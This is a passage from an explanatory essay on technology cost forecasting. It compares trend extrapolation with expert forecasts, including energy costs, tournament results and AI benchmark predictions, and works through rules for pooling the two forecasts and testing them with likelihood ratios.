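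The trend methods forecast 2019 costs better than the experts did. Their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from a climate research centre involved in the work. The trend medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But for five of the six, both medians were above the actual cost. In at least four cases, therefore, the trend forecast was too cautious and the expert forecast even more so, and averaging the two would have given a worse central forecast than the trend alone.

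Meng and colleagues think that widespread policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector during those years. If so, much of the surprise was common to all six technologies, which makes them weaker evidence than six unrelated products would be. The researchers also warn against concluding that trend methods are better in all or most cases. Some of the expert ranges did contain the actual cost.

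The experts were not always more cautious than the trend methods. In forecasts for 2030, the trend methods gave lower costs than the experts for modular technologies, which consist of many small identical units, and higher costs for less modular ones. Solar panels are highly modular, whereas a large power station built to order is not. Adjusting every expert forecast on the assumption that experts are too cautious would therefore move some of these forecasts in the wrong direction.

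The best-documented error in expert forecasts concerns the cost of wind power. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 wind experts in 2015 for *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*. The experts gave a median forecast and a low forecast, which they thought costs had only a 10% chance of falling below. In the five years to 2019, the cost of electricity fell by roughly 30% for onshore wind and by between 28% and 49% for offshore wind. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) acknowledges that both costs had dropped below the experts' low forecasts.

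Possible causes include competitive auctions, which put downward pressure on prices, and turbines that grew much faster than expected. Interest rates and steel prices also fell. The survey team had asked respondents to ignore such changes, but allowing for them closed only a small part of the gap for onshore wind.

For onshore wind, extending the old learning curve would have led to about the same mistake as the experts made. Their median forecast was in line with the long-run rate, but in the five years after the survey, each doubling of onshore capacity came with a cost reduction of 35% to 46%, two to four times that rate. For offshore wind, a trend forecast would probably have been worse than the experts' forecast. Some studies had found offshore costs rising between 2000 and 2014, and the experts correctly expected them to start falling, although they expected much too small a fall.

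The survey team polled a new group of 140 experts in 2020. These experts expected costs to fall by 37% to 49% by 2050, roughly the same percentages as in 2015. Because they started from much lower costs, their forecasts for 2050 were about half the 2015 figures. Updating to the latest price was reasonable, as a random walk with drift also starts there, though it can look like anchoring on the present. The bigger problem was that the 2015 ranges were too narrow to allow for a five-year change of that size.

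The 2015 respondents whose forecasts held up best were more optimistic than the others and gave wider ranges. In 2015 the team had shown everyone an editable default figure for the current cost, and it worried that this had acted as an anchor. In 2020 it made each expert supply their own figure.

Wind experts are not unusual in this respect. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note that reviews of past forecasts find that experts are often seriously overconfident, with outcomes falling outside their ranges too often. In some fields, experts may also have remained too cautious. In *Clean technology cost projections*, Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues (2025) assembled projections from 114 studies and cite recent work that found many projections still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

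Experts may be more useful when the question is closer to what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method from 2024 in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it has to be altered for each customer. The researchers then look up how fast the costs of similar technologies have fallen. When they tested the method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. They tested only three technologies, and two of those are the usual successes. But Kahneman did something similar when he asked Seymour Fox about other textbook teams, and Fox's knowledge of them was more useful than his guess about his own team.

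### A tournament that included disappointments

Energy surveys cover the technologies that researchers chose to study. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered a wider mix of topics, including AI, climate technology and nuclear weapons. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts as participants. Over several months, they made forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and revised their numbers.

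By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those were about AI results that came sooner than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
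| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even a calibrated forecaster sometimes gives 10% to something that happens, but it is more worrying when this occurs four times out of four. All four outcomes reflected the same advance in AI systems, however, so they are not four separate failures.

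The same participants expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from domain experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and domain experts 600,000.

In both fields, domain experts expected more progress than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on hydrogen and air capture. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results for AI or hydrogen alone don't show which group forecasts technology better in general.

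Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change method, but the median did not beat the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions favoured simple methods because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The overall result is therefore weaker evidence for extending trends in a fast-moving field such as AI.

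In this tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was no guide to whose views about the distant future to trust. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither the participants who had been right about the mathematics Olympiad nor those who had been wrong agreed among themselves about catastrophe.

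### AI benchmarks and revenue

The institute's later expert panel has already underestimated AI progress on another benchmark. In late 2025 the institute asked the panel to predict the best score any AI system would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarterly set of problems soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

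The miss looks less dramatic in terms of problems solved. A reader commented on the institute's post that the set contained only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The forecast of 14% amounted to about two. A system that could solve 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in 20. The record is also the best score from several systems, which makes a lucky result more likely. Later sets of problems may be harder, but the question is about the best score, so the answer for 2026 can no longer be below 33%. The experts were too cautious, though one set of 15 problems is a poor measure of how much.

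A less cautious group forecast benchmark results more accurately over one year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts by 421 people for the end of 2025. The AI Digest had recruited most of these people through social media and its newsletter. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

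| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
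| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks, but revenue was almost twice what they expected, and public concern was much lower than they expected. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the companies' combined rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but tripling even the correct figure would have given only $19 billion. Respondents who expected AI to transform the world within a few years were still too cautious about how fast AI companies' sales would grow.

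The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The median of all the forecasts combined was almost exactly right. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later.

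Some respondents also gave ranges they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. For RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges did, so respondents were slightly underconfident on those questions. Only 70% did for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Each percentage covers many people's ranges for a single outcome, so one unusual year for AI companies could explain the poor result on revenue. Still, respondents were most overconfident where they had the least data to extrapolate from.

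### When experts expected too much

American nuclear power is the main counterexample to the idea that experts underestimate progress. For decades, forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three. Forecasters have made the same error more recently. Gambhir and colleagues use nuclear power to illustrate forecasts that overestimated cost reductions, and offshore wind to illustrate forecasts that underestimated them. They suggest that in both cases forecasters paid too little attention to how a technology develops, including whether it has supportive policies, a growing market and public acceptance.

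Nuclear power, however, is a poor argument for trusting experts over trends. Its cost rose in Farmer and Lafond's data, so extending the trend would have meant predicting further increases. The forecasters who expected it to get cheaper were contradicting the trend. The case does count against assuming that experts always err on the side of caution.

Military forecasters in the 1990s had a mixed record. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any developed country had a tested system, had put it on sale, or was using it, even experimentally.

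The average score was 0.76. Statements about information technology, such as sensors, command systems and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technology averaged 0.65. Statements about platforms (the vehicles and aircraft that carry soldiers and equipment) averaged 0.66, and those about weapons aimed at targets in direct view averaged 0.50. A study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap, with about 80% correct in computing and communications and less than half in other fields. Its author suggested that computing was easier to forecast because it already had long, steady trends in 1967.

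These scores are generous to the forecasters. Kott and Perconti dropped statements too vague to judge, and they turned "may be possible if research succeeds" into a plain prediction, which could count for or against the original writer. They also couldn't penalise anyone for failing to foresee a technology, a limitation they call profound. And it is easier to predict correctly that something will exist by 2020 than to predict when it will appear. Another study they cite counted a forecast as successful only if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. By that test, only 14% of technology forecasts 11 or more years ahead succeeded.

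### How far the evidence reaches

The evidence against expert caution comes from very few technologies. Meng and colleagues covered six, all in one sector, and the wind surveys cover two versions of one technology. Wind and solar costs also fell in the same decade, partly for the same reasons, such as government support and cheap finance, so papers about them are not fully independent evidence.

The way researchers found these cases may also have favoured trends. Researchers tend to survey experts about technologies that governments already care about, and they can score a forecast only if someone kept recording the cost. Designs that never reached the market usually fail both conditions. The collection by Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues leaves out nuclear power, partly because it has fewer detailed projections and its costs vary so much by site. The 2022 tournament best answers this objection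 because its organisers wrote the questions before anyone knew which technologies would succeed. Experts were too optimistic about some of the technologies, but individuals still did no better than a simple trend.

Most of the forecasts also had short horizons. The tournament's resolved questions looked at most about three years ahead, the wind test covered five years, and no forecast in the comparison by Meng and colleagues ran for more than ten. A serious error about the rate of progress can look small in a short test. An expert who underestimates the yearly fall in log cost by 0.03 will forecast a cost about 6% too high after two years, but about 35% too high after ten. A short test can also make an expert who correctly foresaw a bottleneck look wrong, if the bottleneck appears only after the test ends.

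The evidence that experts' ranges are too narrow is stronger than the evidence that their medians are too cautious. Ranges are too narrow in the energy comparison, the wind surveys and general reviews of technology forecasts, but the direction of the error varies by technology. A forecaster who knows nothing else about a product therefore has better grounds for widening the experts' range than for moving their median.

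### Correcting the invented experts

The experts on the invented product gave a median of 70 and a 90% range from 49 to 100. In a bell curve, a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the median. The chance of a cost below 50 then takes three steps:

1. The distance from 70 to 100 in logarithms is 0.357. Dividing by 1.645 gives a standard deviation of about 0.217.
2. The distance from 70 down to 50 is 0.336, or about 1.55 standard deviations.
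3. About 6% of a bell curve lies further below the median than that.

Read literally, the experts' forecast gives a 6% chance of a cost below 50, compared with 65% from the trend. To allow for overconfidence, the forecaster can multiply the standard deviation and leave the median at 70:

| Spread multiplied by | 90% range for cost | Chance below 50 | Chance of no fall at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as stated) | 49 to 100 | 6% | 5% |
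| 1.5 | 41 to 120 | 15% | 14% |
| 2 | 34 to 143 | 22% | 21% |
| 3 | 24 to 204 | 30% | 29% |

Doubling the spread raises the chance from 6% to about 22%. The chance that the cost will not fall at all also rises, from 5% to 21%, about twice the trend's 10%.

The factor of two is illustrative, and no study has established it as the right correction. Using it means assuming that experts' 90% ranges contain the outcome only about 59% of the time. The one-year revenue forecasts in Epoch AI's review imply a smaller factor. Their 80% ranges contained the outcome 58% of the time, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 if the errors follow a bell curve centred on the forecasts. The wind experts' forecasts were far enough off after five years to suggest a larger factor. A forecaster who has past ranges from the same experts should count how many contained the outcome and calculate the factor from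 that.

He could also lower the median, on the grounds that experts have been too cautious about mass-produced products. With the doubled spread, lowering it from 70 to 60 would raise the chance of a cost below 50 to about 34%. But if his only reason is that the product's own price has been falling faster than the experts expect, he should leave the median at 70, because the trend forecast already includes those prices and he would be counting them twice.

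## Combining the two into one forecast

Doubling the experts' spread gives a 22% chance that the invented product will cost less than 50 in ten years. Extrapolating the trend gives 70% if yearly shocks are independent, or 65% after correcting for autocorrelation. The calculations below start from 70% because the simpler model is easier to follow, and a table then shows what changes with 65%.

### Rules for averaging

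The simplest rule is the *linear pool*, a weighted average of the probabilities. With p for the trend's probability, q for the experts' and w for the weight on the trend:

pooled probability = w·p + (1 − w)·q

Averaging the two forecasts with equal weights gives a 46% chance of a cost below 50 (half of 70% plus half of 22%). Equal weights suit a forecaster who thinks that either past progress will continue or the experts have spotted a real slowdown, and who considers the two equally likely. The same average gives a 12% chance that the cost will not fall at all, because it includes the pessimistic tail of the experts' forecast.

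Linear averaging has several known faults, which Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) describe in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. One is that the result depends on the order in which a person averages with others. A person who starts at 30%, and averages first with someone at 50% and then with someone at 80%, ends at 60%. In the opposite order, she ends at 52.5%. A forecaster can avoid this by averaging all the forecasts at once.

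Their other main example involves two coins. One person thinks each coin has a one-in-three chance of landing heads, another thinks the chance is two in three, and both think one toss has no effect on the other. Under the average of their forecasts, a head on the first coin raises the chance of a head on the second from 1/2 to 5/9. This is the right response for someone who believes that one of the two people is correct, because a head is evidence for the person who expected heads. Easwaran and colleagues count it as a fault, since both people agreed that the tosses were independent. A forecaster who has pooled a trend with expert opinion should likewise give the trend more weight if next year's price falls fast, because the fall is evidence for the trend.

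The *geometric mean of odds* averages on a different scale:

pooled odds = (odds from the trend)^w × (odds from the experts)^(1 − w)

The odds here are 2.35 and 0.28. Their product is 0.66, and the square root of that is 0.81, which corresponds to a probability of 45%. The result is close to the linear pool's because neither source is near 0 or 1. If one source gave 50% and the other 0.1%, the linear pool would give 25% and the geometric mean 3%. The geometric mean therefore works well only if extreme probabilities reflect real knowledge. If one source gives 0%, the geometric mean is also 0%, whatever the other gives.

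*Precision weighting* combines the two distributions of log cost instead of the two probabilities. It treats each median as a measurement of the future cost and weights it by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by its variance. It assumes that the errors of the two sources are independent and average out to zero. With medians M₁ and M₂ and variances V₁ and V₂:

- combined median = (M₁/V₁ + M₂/V₂) / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂)
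- combined variance = 1 / (1/V₁ + 1/V₂)

For the invented product, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The trend has a median log change of −1.00 and a variance of 0.34, so its precision is about 3.0.
2. The experts have a median of −0.36 and, with the doubled spread, a variance of 0.19, so their precision is about 5.3.
3. The trend gets 3.0/8.3, or 36%, of the weight. The combined median is −0.59, which is a cost of 56.
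4. The combined standard deviation is 0.35. A cost of 50 lies about 0.31 standard deviations below the median, so the chance of a lower cost is 38%.

Precision weighting gives overconfident sources more influence than careful ones. Halving a source's stated spread quadruples its weight, even if the source has learned nothing new. With the experts' original spread, the trend gets only 12% of the weight and the chance of a cost below 50 drops to 10%. Experts' ranges tend to be too narrow, so a forecaster should correct them before using precision weighting.

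### Errors in common

Precision weighting can also allow for correlated errors. If the errors have correlation ρ and standard deviations S₁ for the trend and S₂ for the experts, their covariance is C = ρ·S₁·S₂, and the best weight on the trend is (V₂ − C)/(V₁ + V₂ − 2C). At a correlation of 0.5, the trend's weight falls from 36% to 23%, and the chance of a cost below 50 falls to 32%. The trend loses weight because it is the less precise source and, when the errors are correlated, adds less new information.

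| Rule | Trend 70%, experts 22% | Trend 65%, experts 22% | Trend 70%, experts uncorrected (6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 46% | 44% | 38% |
| Geometric mean of odds, equal weights | 45% | 42% | 28% |
| Precision weighting, independent errors | 38% | 31% | 10% |
| Precision weighting, correlation 0.5 | 32% | 24% | 4% |

The 4% in the last column is lower than either source's own figure because the formula gives the trend a negative weight. A more optimistic trend would therefore make the combined forecast more pessimistic. With the corrected expert forecast, the trend's weight also becomes negative once the correlation passes about 0.75. The answer is mathematically right if the variances and the correlation are exactly right, but nobody knows them well enough to rely on it.

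The two forecasts' errors are probably correlated, partly because the experts have studied the same twenty years of prices. An unforeseen war or shortage would also make both forecasts wrong in the same direction. In the trend model, such future shocks account for 0.225 of the variance of 0.34, and they would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift. Their standard deviation is 0.47, while the experts' is only 0.43 even after doubling. So even the corrected expert forecast implies that the experts can foresee some of the shocks, or know that the next ten years will be calmer than the last twenty.

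It is safer to combine the two estimates of the drift and then add the shocks once. The trend's drift is −0.10 a year, and the experts' median implies −0.036. If both estimates are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the combined drift is −0.068 and the median cost in ten years is 51. The standard deviation is 0.53, and the chance of a cost below 50 is 49%. This calculation ignores the experts' stated range, which is an advantage if the forecaster distrusts that range.

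### What the experts have already seen

A Bayesian forecaster treats other people's opinions as data, much like readings from an instrument whose faults he knows. An early source is Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, which considers a decision maker who knows little, consults several experts and has to form one distribution from theirs. Morris developed the idea in the 1970s. Clemen and Winkler (1999), in *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis*, reviewed the methods that had grown up by then, and in *Aggregating probability distributions* (Clemen and Winkler, 2007) they note that forecasting techniques and scientific models can be sources too. The rule is the one for any evidence:

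new odds = old odds × (chance of this opinion if the event will happen) / (chance of this opinion if it will not)

The difficulty is working out the ratio. Suppose two people in separate rooms each toss the same drawing pin ten times. It lands point up eight times for one and three times for the other, so together they have seen eleven in twenty. If both started with no opinion about the pin, a listener can reach the conclusion he would draw from all twenty tosses without hearing the counts. He multiplies their probabilities for each possible bias of the pin and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, explain that multiplying opinions about an objective chance adds the other person's evidence to one's own, which Dietrich had proved earlier. But if both people had watched the same ten tosses, multiplying would count every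 toss twice.

For a yes-or-no question, the rule means multiplying the odds. Easwaran and colleagues call this *Upco*, short for "updating on the credences of others". For the invented product, the combined odds are 2.35 × 0.28 = 0.66, a probability of 40%.

The experts have seen the data used in the trend model, along with other evidence. Easwaran and colleagues allow for shared knowledge with a *break-even point*, the probability that a source would give without any evidence of its own. In their example, three friends live in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny. None has seen a weather report, so each gives an 80% chance of sun on Saturday, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying their odds gives 64 to 1, or about 98%, even though none of them has added any evidence. Dividing by the break-even odds of 4 to 1 twice, once for each friend after the first, brings the answer back to 80%.

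For the trend and the experts, with the same break-even point for both, the corrected rule is:

pooled odds = (odds from the trend × odds from the experts) / break-even odds

| Break-even point | Pooled chance of a cost below 50 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 72% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 22% |

The 20% row applies if the experts never used the price record and started from a belief that only about one product in five halves in cost within ten years. Their 22% would then be very slight evidence for a halving, so the pooled figure would be a little higher than the trend's own. The 70% row applies if the experts started from the trend and came down to 22% because of other things they know. Their figure would then already include all of the trend's evidence, so the forecaster should adopt it.

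The more fully the experts have used the price record, the less a separate trend forecast adds, so double counting is not by itself a reason to discount the experts. But they may know the record without using it. Seymour Fox knew how long similar textbook projects had taken, yet he didn't use that knowledge when he first estimated how long Kahneman's would take. To help find out whether the experts used the record, a forecaster can ask them what they would have predicted from the prices alone.

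If the experts answer about 37, the forecaster can ask what moved them to 70. Lowering the chance that the cost falls below 50 from 70% to 22% divides the odds by about 8, so their other evidence must be about eight times as likely if the cost stays above 50 as if it falls below. One material accounts for 15 of today's cost of 100 and can't get cheaper, so the other costs must fall from 85 to 35 for the total to reach 50. The trend model gives that about a 58% chance, which divides the odds by less than 2, far short of the 8 needed. Unless the experts have much stronger reasons, the forecaster should not move all the way to their figure.

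### Going beyond both forecasts

An average always lies between the forecasts that went into it, but sometimes the combined forecast should fall outside that range. Easwaran and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% confident of a drug dose and an equally good colleague, working independently, is 96% confident of the same dose. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident, even though her colleague's calculation agrees with hers. Multiplying the odds would raise her confidence to 99.9%.

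Some forecasters push a pooled probability towards 0 or 1 by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. With two sources and equal weights, squaring the geometric mean of the odds is the same as multiplying the odds. Pushing the probability this way is justified when the sources agree about which way the evidence points and hold separate pieces of it. Suppose two people with the same background knowledge both start at 70%, collect new evidence independently, and each arrive at 80%. The corrected rule, which counts their shared starting point only once, gives 87%, because each has found something the other has not. If they had both read the same report, the right answer would have been 80%.

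The trend and the expert forecasts differ on whether a cost below 50 is more likely than not, but both put the chance of a cost below 80 above one half. The trend gives 91% and the corrected expert forecasts give 62%. Multiplying the odds gives 94%, while taking their geometric mean gives 80%. The forecaster should not go above 91% unless the experts' optimism is based on evidence other than the price record, such as a cheaper process already running in a pilot plant.

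### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters who weight each forecast by its past accuracy often do no better than those who take a plain average. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. It arises partly because the estimated weights contain errors of their own.

Suppose two sources make independent, unbiased errors, and the typical error of one is 25% larger than the other's. The ideal weight on the better source is 61%. An even split gives an error variance only 5% above the ideal, so finding the exact weight would gain little. A weight estimated from six past cases, the number of technologies Meng and colleagues had, would fall between 27% and 87% about nine times in ten. On average, using such an estimate would give an error variance about 14% above the ideal, which is worse than the even split.

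When two sources have independent errors, their equal-weight average beats the better source alone only if the worse source's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better one's. This is because the variance of the average is a quarter of the sum of the two variances, which is smaller than the better source's variance only if the worse source's variance is less than three times as large. If a long record shows a bigger gap, the forecaster should give the worse source less weight or drop it.

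Averaging cannot cancel a known bias, because the errors consistently go the same way. If experts' medians for similar products have been 30% too high on average, giving their median and an unbiased trend equal weight still leaves a bias of about 14%. It is better to correct the experts' median before averaging. When both medians err in the same direction, as they mostly did in the energy comparison, no weight between 0 and 1 can remove the error.

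### Whether to defer at all

Philosophers ask the more basic question of how far anyone should move towards a person who disagrees. They usually begin with *epistemic peers*, a term Kelly (2006) applies to people who are equals in general intellectual virtues, such as intelligence, honesty and thoroughness, and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments. *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (Jehle and Fitelson 2009) quotes a standard case from Christensen, in which a group of friends split a restaurant bill. Suppose Ann works out that each person owes $43, Ben works out $45, and the two are normally equally good at this.

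The *equal weight view* holds that Ann should give Ben's answer the same weight as her own. The argument runs:

1. Before they compared answers, Ann thought that Ben was as likely to be right as she was.
2. When she judges which of them made the mistake, she may not rely on the calculation in dispute.
3. Without that calculation, she has no reason to favour her own answer.
4. She should therefore give the two answers equal weight.

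Most of the dispute is over the rule against relying on the disputed reasoning. Christensen (2009), in *Disagreement as evidence*, identifies a principle of this kind as what divides the camps. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that rejecting equal weight leads to an absurd result. Ann could conclude that she was better at arithmetic than Ben without ever checking a bill, just by noting each disagreement and assuming that he had made most of the mistakes.

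Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, defends the *total evidence view* instead:

1. What it is reasonable to believe depends on all the evidence, including the evidence that the two people started with.
2. If Ben added up correctly and Ann did not, the bill still supports his answer after they disagree.
3. Equal weight lets the two opinions settle the matter by themselves, so two people who had both reasoned badly could make their beliefs reasonable just by averaging them.
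4. Ann should therefore take account of both opinions and of the bill itself.

Kelly's view gives Ann little help while she can't check the bill, because she cannot tell whether she is the one who added up correctly. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that equal weight is itself a philosophical position. Able philosophers reject it, so its supporters seem bound by their own rule to become less sure of it. That is awkward for a general theory, but it doesn't show that splitting the difference is bad advice about restaurant bills.

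Easwaran and colleagues avoid part of this dispute by not requiring peers to have the same evidence. They argue from three premises: another person's credence is evidence, Bayes' rule determines how evidence should change belief, and the size of the change depends on how reliable the person is. They also distinguish equal weight from averaging. To them, treating two people equally means only that the result would be the same if the two had swapped opinions, and both multiplying their odds and averaging meet that condition.

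A trend model cannot be a peer in Kelly's sense, because it has no honesty or thoroughness and the only evidence behind it is twenty yearly price changes. The argument for equal weight assumes that the two sides are peers, so it does not apply here. A forecaster can still weight the model and the experts equally, but needs a statistical reason, such as hindcasts in which similar models were about as accurate as similar experts.

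On the total evidence view, he should look at the data and assumptions behind the 70% before treating it as an opinion. This is easier with a model than with a person, because he can inspect every step. Easwaran and colleagues' approach requires only a measure of reliability, and the model's thousands of hindcasts provide a better one than most experts can offer.

Elga also describes a *guru*, an adviser whose judgment someone defers to completely. That person should believe what the guru would believe if she had the person's extra evidence. Working this out for a human guru takes guesswork, but a forecaster can add the evidence to a model and run it again. In the earlier example, adding the engineer's 20% chance of a trend break lowered the probability from 65% to 55%. So even a forecaster who trusts the model completely on price records can use experts to learn what to add to it.

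### Asking about traits instead of costs

Every rule so far takes the experts' cost forecast as given. A forecaster can also ask experts about things they are better placed to judge, such as how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs. Sievert and colleagues did this in the 2024 method mentioned earlier, which they developed to project the cost of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. They used an earlier classification by Malhotra and Schmidt to match the experts' ratings to the learning rates of existing technologies.

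*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* applies these ratings to two new kinds of geothermal plant. Conventional plants depend on natural hot water and permeable rock. Enhanced systems create cracks in the rock, while closed-loop systems circulate a fluid through sealed wells. Eleven experts took part, and the researchers converted their ratings to a scale from 1 to 3, where 3 is the most complex or the most customised:

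| Type of plant | Project complexity | Need for customisation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Enhanced | 2.5 | about 2.4 |
| Closed-loop | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Both new designs scored worse than conventional plants on complexity and little or no better on customisation. Conventional plants themselves have a poor cost record. Across 206 plants with cost data, costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of world capacity. In the United States they fell by 18% per doubling, although the researchers are only 70% confident that American costs fell at all. They conclude that the new designs are unlikely to bring fast cost reductions worldwide but could do well locally, in places with uniform geology and an oil and gas industry to learn from. This trait-based forecast is more cautious than a 2024 report by the International Energy Agency, which asked experts about costs directly and projected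 reductions of up to 80% by 2035.

The same group at ETH Zurich found a similar result for fusion power. The IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost* reports that the group's evidence-backed range of learning rates differs greatly from the rates earlier studies assumed, and that costs will probably fall more slowly than those studies predicted.

The method did well in its test on solar panels and two other technologies, but the researchers already knew the costs when they ran it. People who know that solar panels became cheap may find it easy to call them simple. A technology's traits can also change with policy. According to the geothermal paper, nuclear construction costs stayed stable or fell where countries such as France and South Korea built standard designs in series, and rose in the United States, where designs varied from site to site.

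For the invented product, suppose the ratings implied a learning rate of 15%, compared with 21% in its own record. If the log of cumulative production keeps rising by 0.30 a year, log cost would fall by 0.07 a year and the median in ten years would be just under 50. This forecast uses the experts' knowledge but avoids their anchoring on today's price. The forecaster could use it in place of the experts' median of 70 in any of the pooling rules, provided he collected the ratings before telling the experts what learning rate each one implied.

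### Choosing a rule

A forecaster can choose in this order:

1. Ask what evidence each source used. If the experts made full use of the price record and have good further reasons, start from their forecast. If they ignored the record, treat the trend as separate evidence.
2. Correct each source for faults that past forecasts have shown, such as narrow ranges or a biased median.
3. Use the linear pool if the sources are rival accounts of the future and one of them is probably right. If they are two rough estimates of the same rate of progress, average the drifts and add the shocks once.
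4. Use equal weights unless a long record shows a large difference in accuracy.
5. Push the result beyond both forecasts only if they agree on the direction and rest on separate evidence.
6. Try one or two other reasonable rules, and report the range if the decision depends on the choice.

For the invented product, this gives a combined forecast of about 45%. The linear pool gives 46% with the simpler trend model and 44% with the wider one, and averaging the drifts gives 49%. Precision weighting gives a lower figure, but it relies on a spread for the experts, which nobody has measured well.

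Different rules can give results from 22% to 72% for the same product, so anyone who wants a particular answer can probably find a rule that gives it. It is a bad sign if the forecaster chose the weight after seeing the pooled figure, or if he gives the trend 63% of the weight and can't explain why he didn't choose 50%. Correcting only one side's faults is also suspicious, for instance widening the experts' range while ignoring the trend breaks they warn about. A forecaster can test his weights by imagining the forecasts swapped, with the trend pointing to 70 and the experts to 37, as could happen with a technology like nuclear power. If he would then want to change the weights, he should be able to give a reason other than the answer they produce.

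## Choosing observations that would tell the two apart

The pooled forecast gives the invented product about a 45% chance of costing less than 50 in ten years. When next year's price comes in, supporters of both forecasts may well claim it proves them right. To judge these claims, the forecaster has to work out how differently the two sides expected the price to behave.

### Evidence from one year's price

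A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The red sky in the earlier example has a likelihood ratio of 3.

To calculate one for a price, the forecaster has to turn each side's view into a definite claim. Suppose the trend's supporters hold that log cost falls by 0.10 a year, and the experts, going by their median of 70, hold that it falls by 0.036. Both expect yearly noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. If x is the change in log cost over the year, the bell curve gives:

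ln(likelihood ratio) = −0.064 × (x + 0.068) / 0.0225

Here 0.064 is the difference between the two drifts, −0.068 is the point halfway between them, and 0.0225 is the variance of the noise. A positive result favours the trend. The last column below is for someone who initially thinks both sides are equally likely to be right.

| Price next year | Likelihood ratio, trend to experts | Chance that the trend is right |
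|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.56 | 61% |
| 90 | 1.11 | 53% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 110 | 0.63 | 39% |

Even a price of 80, about twice the fall that the trend predicts, leaves plenty of room for the experts to be right.

The chance that the price will be below 50 after ten years changes more than these figures suggest. With the drifts fixed, that chance is 74% under the trend and 24% under the expert forecasts, for an average of 49%. If next year's price is 80, the average rises to 65%. About 11 points of that 16-point rise come from starting the remaining nine years at a lower price, which both sides would accept, and only 5 come from the trend's greater credibility.

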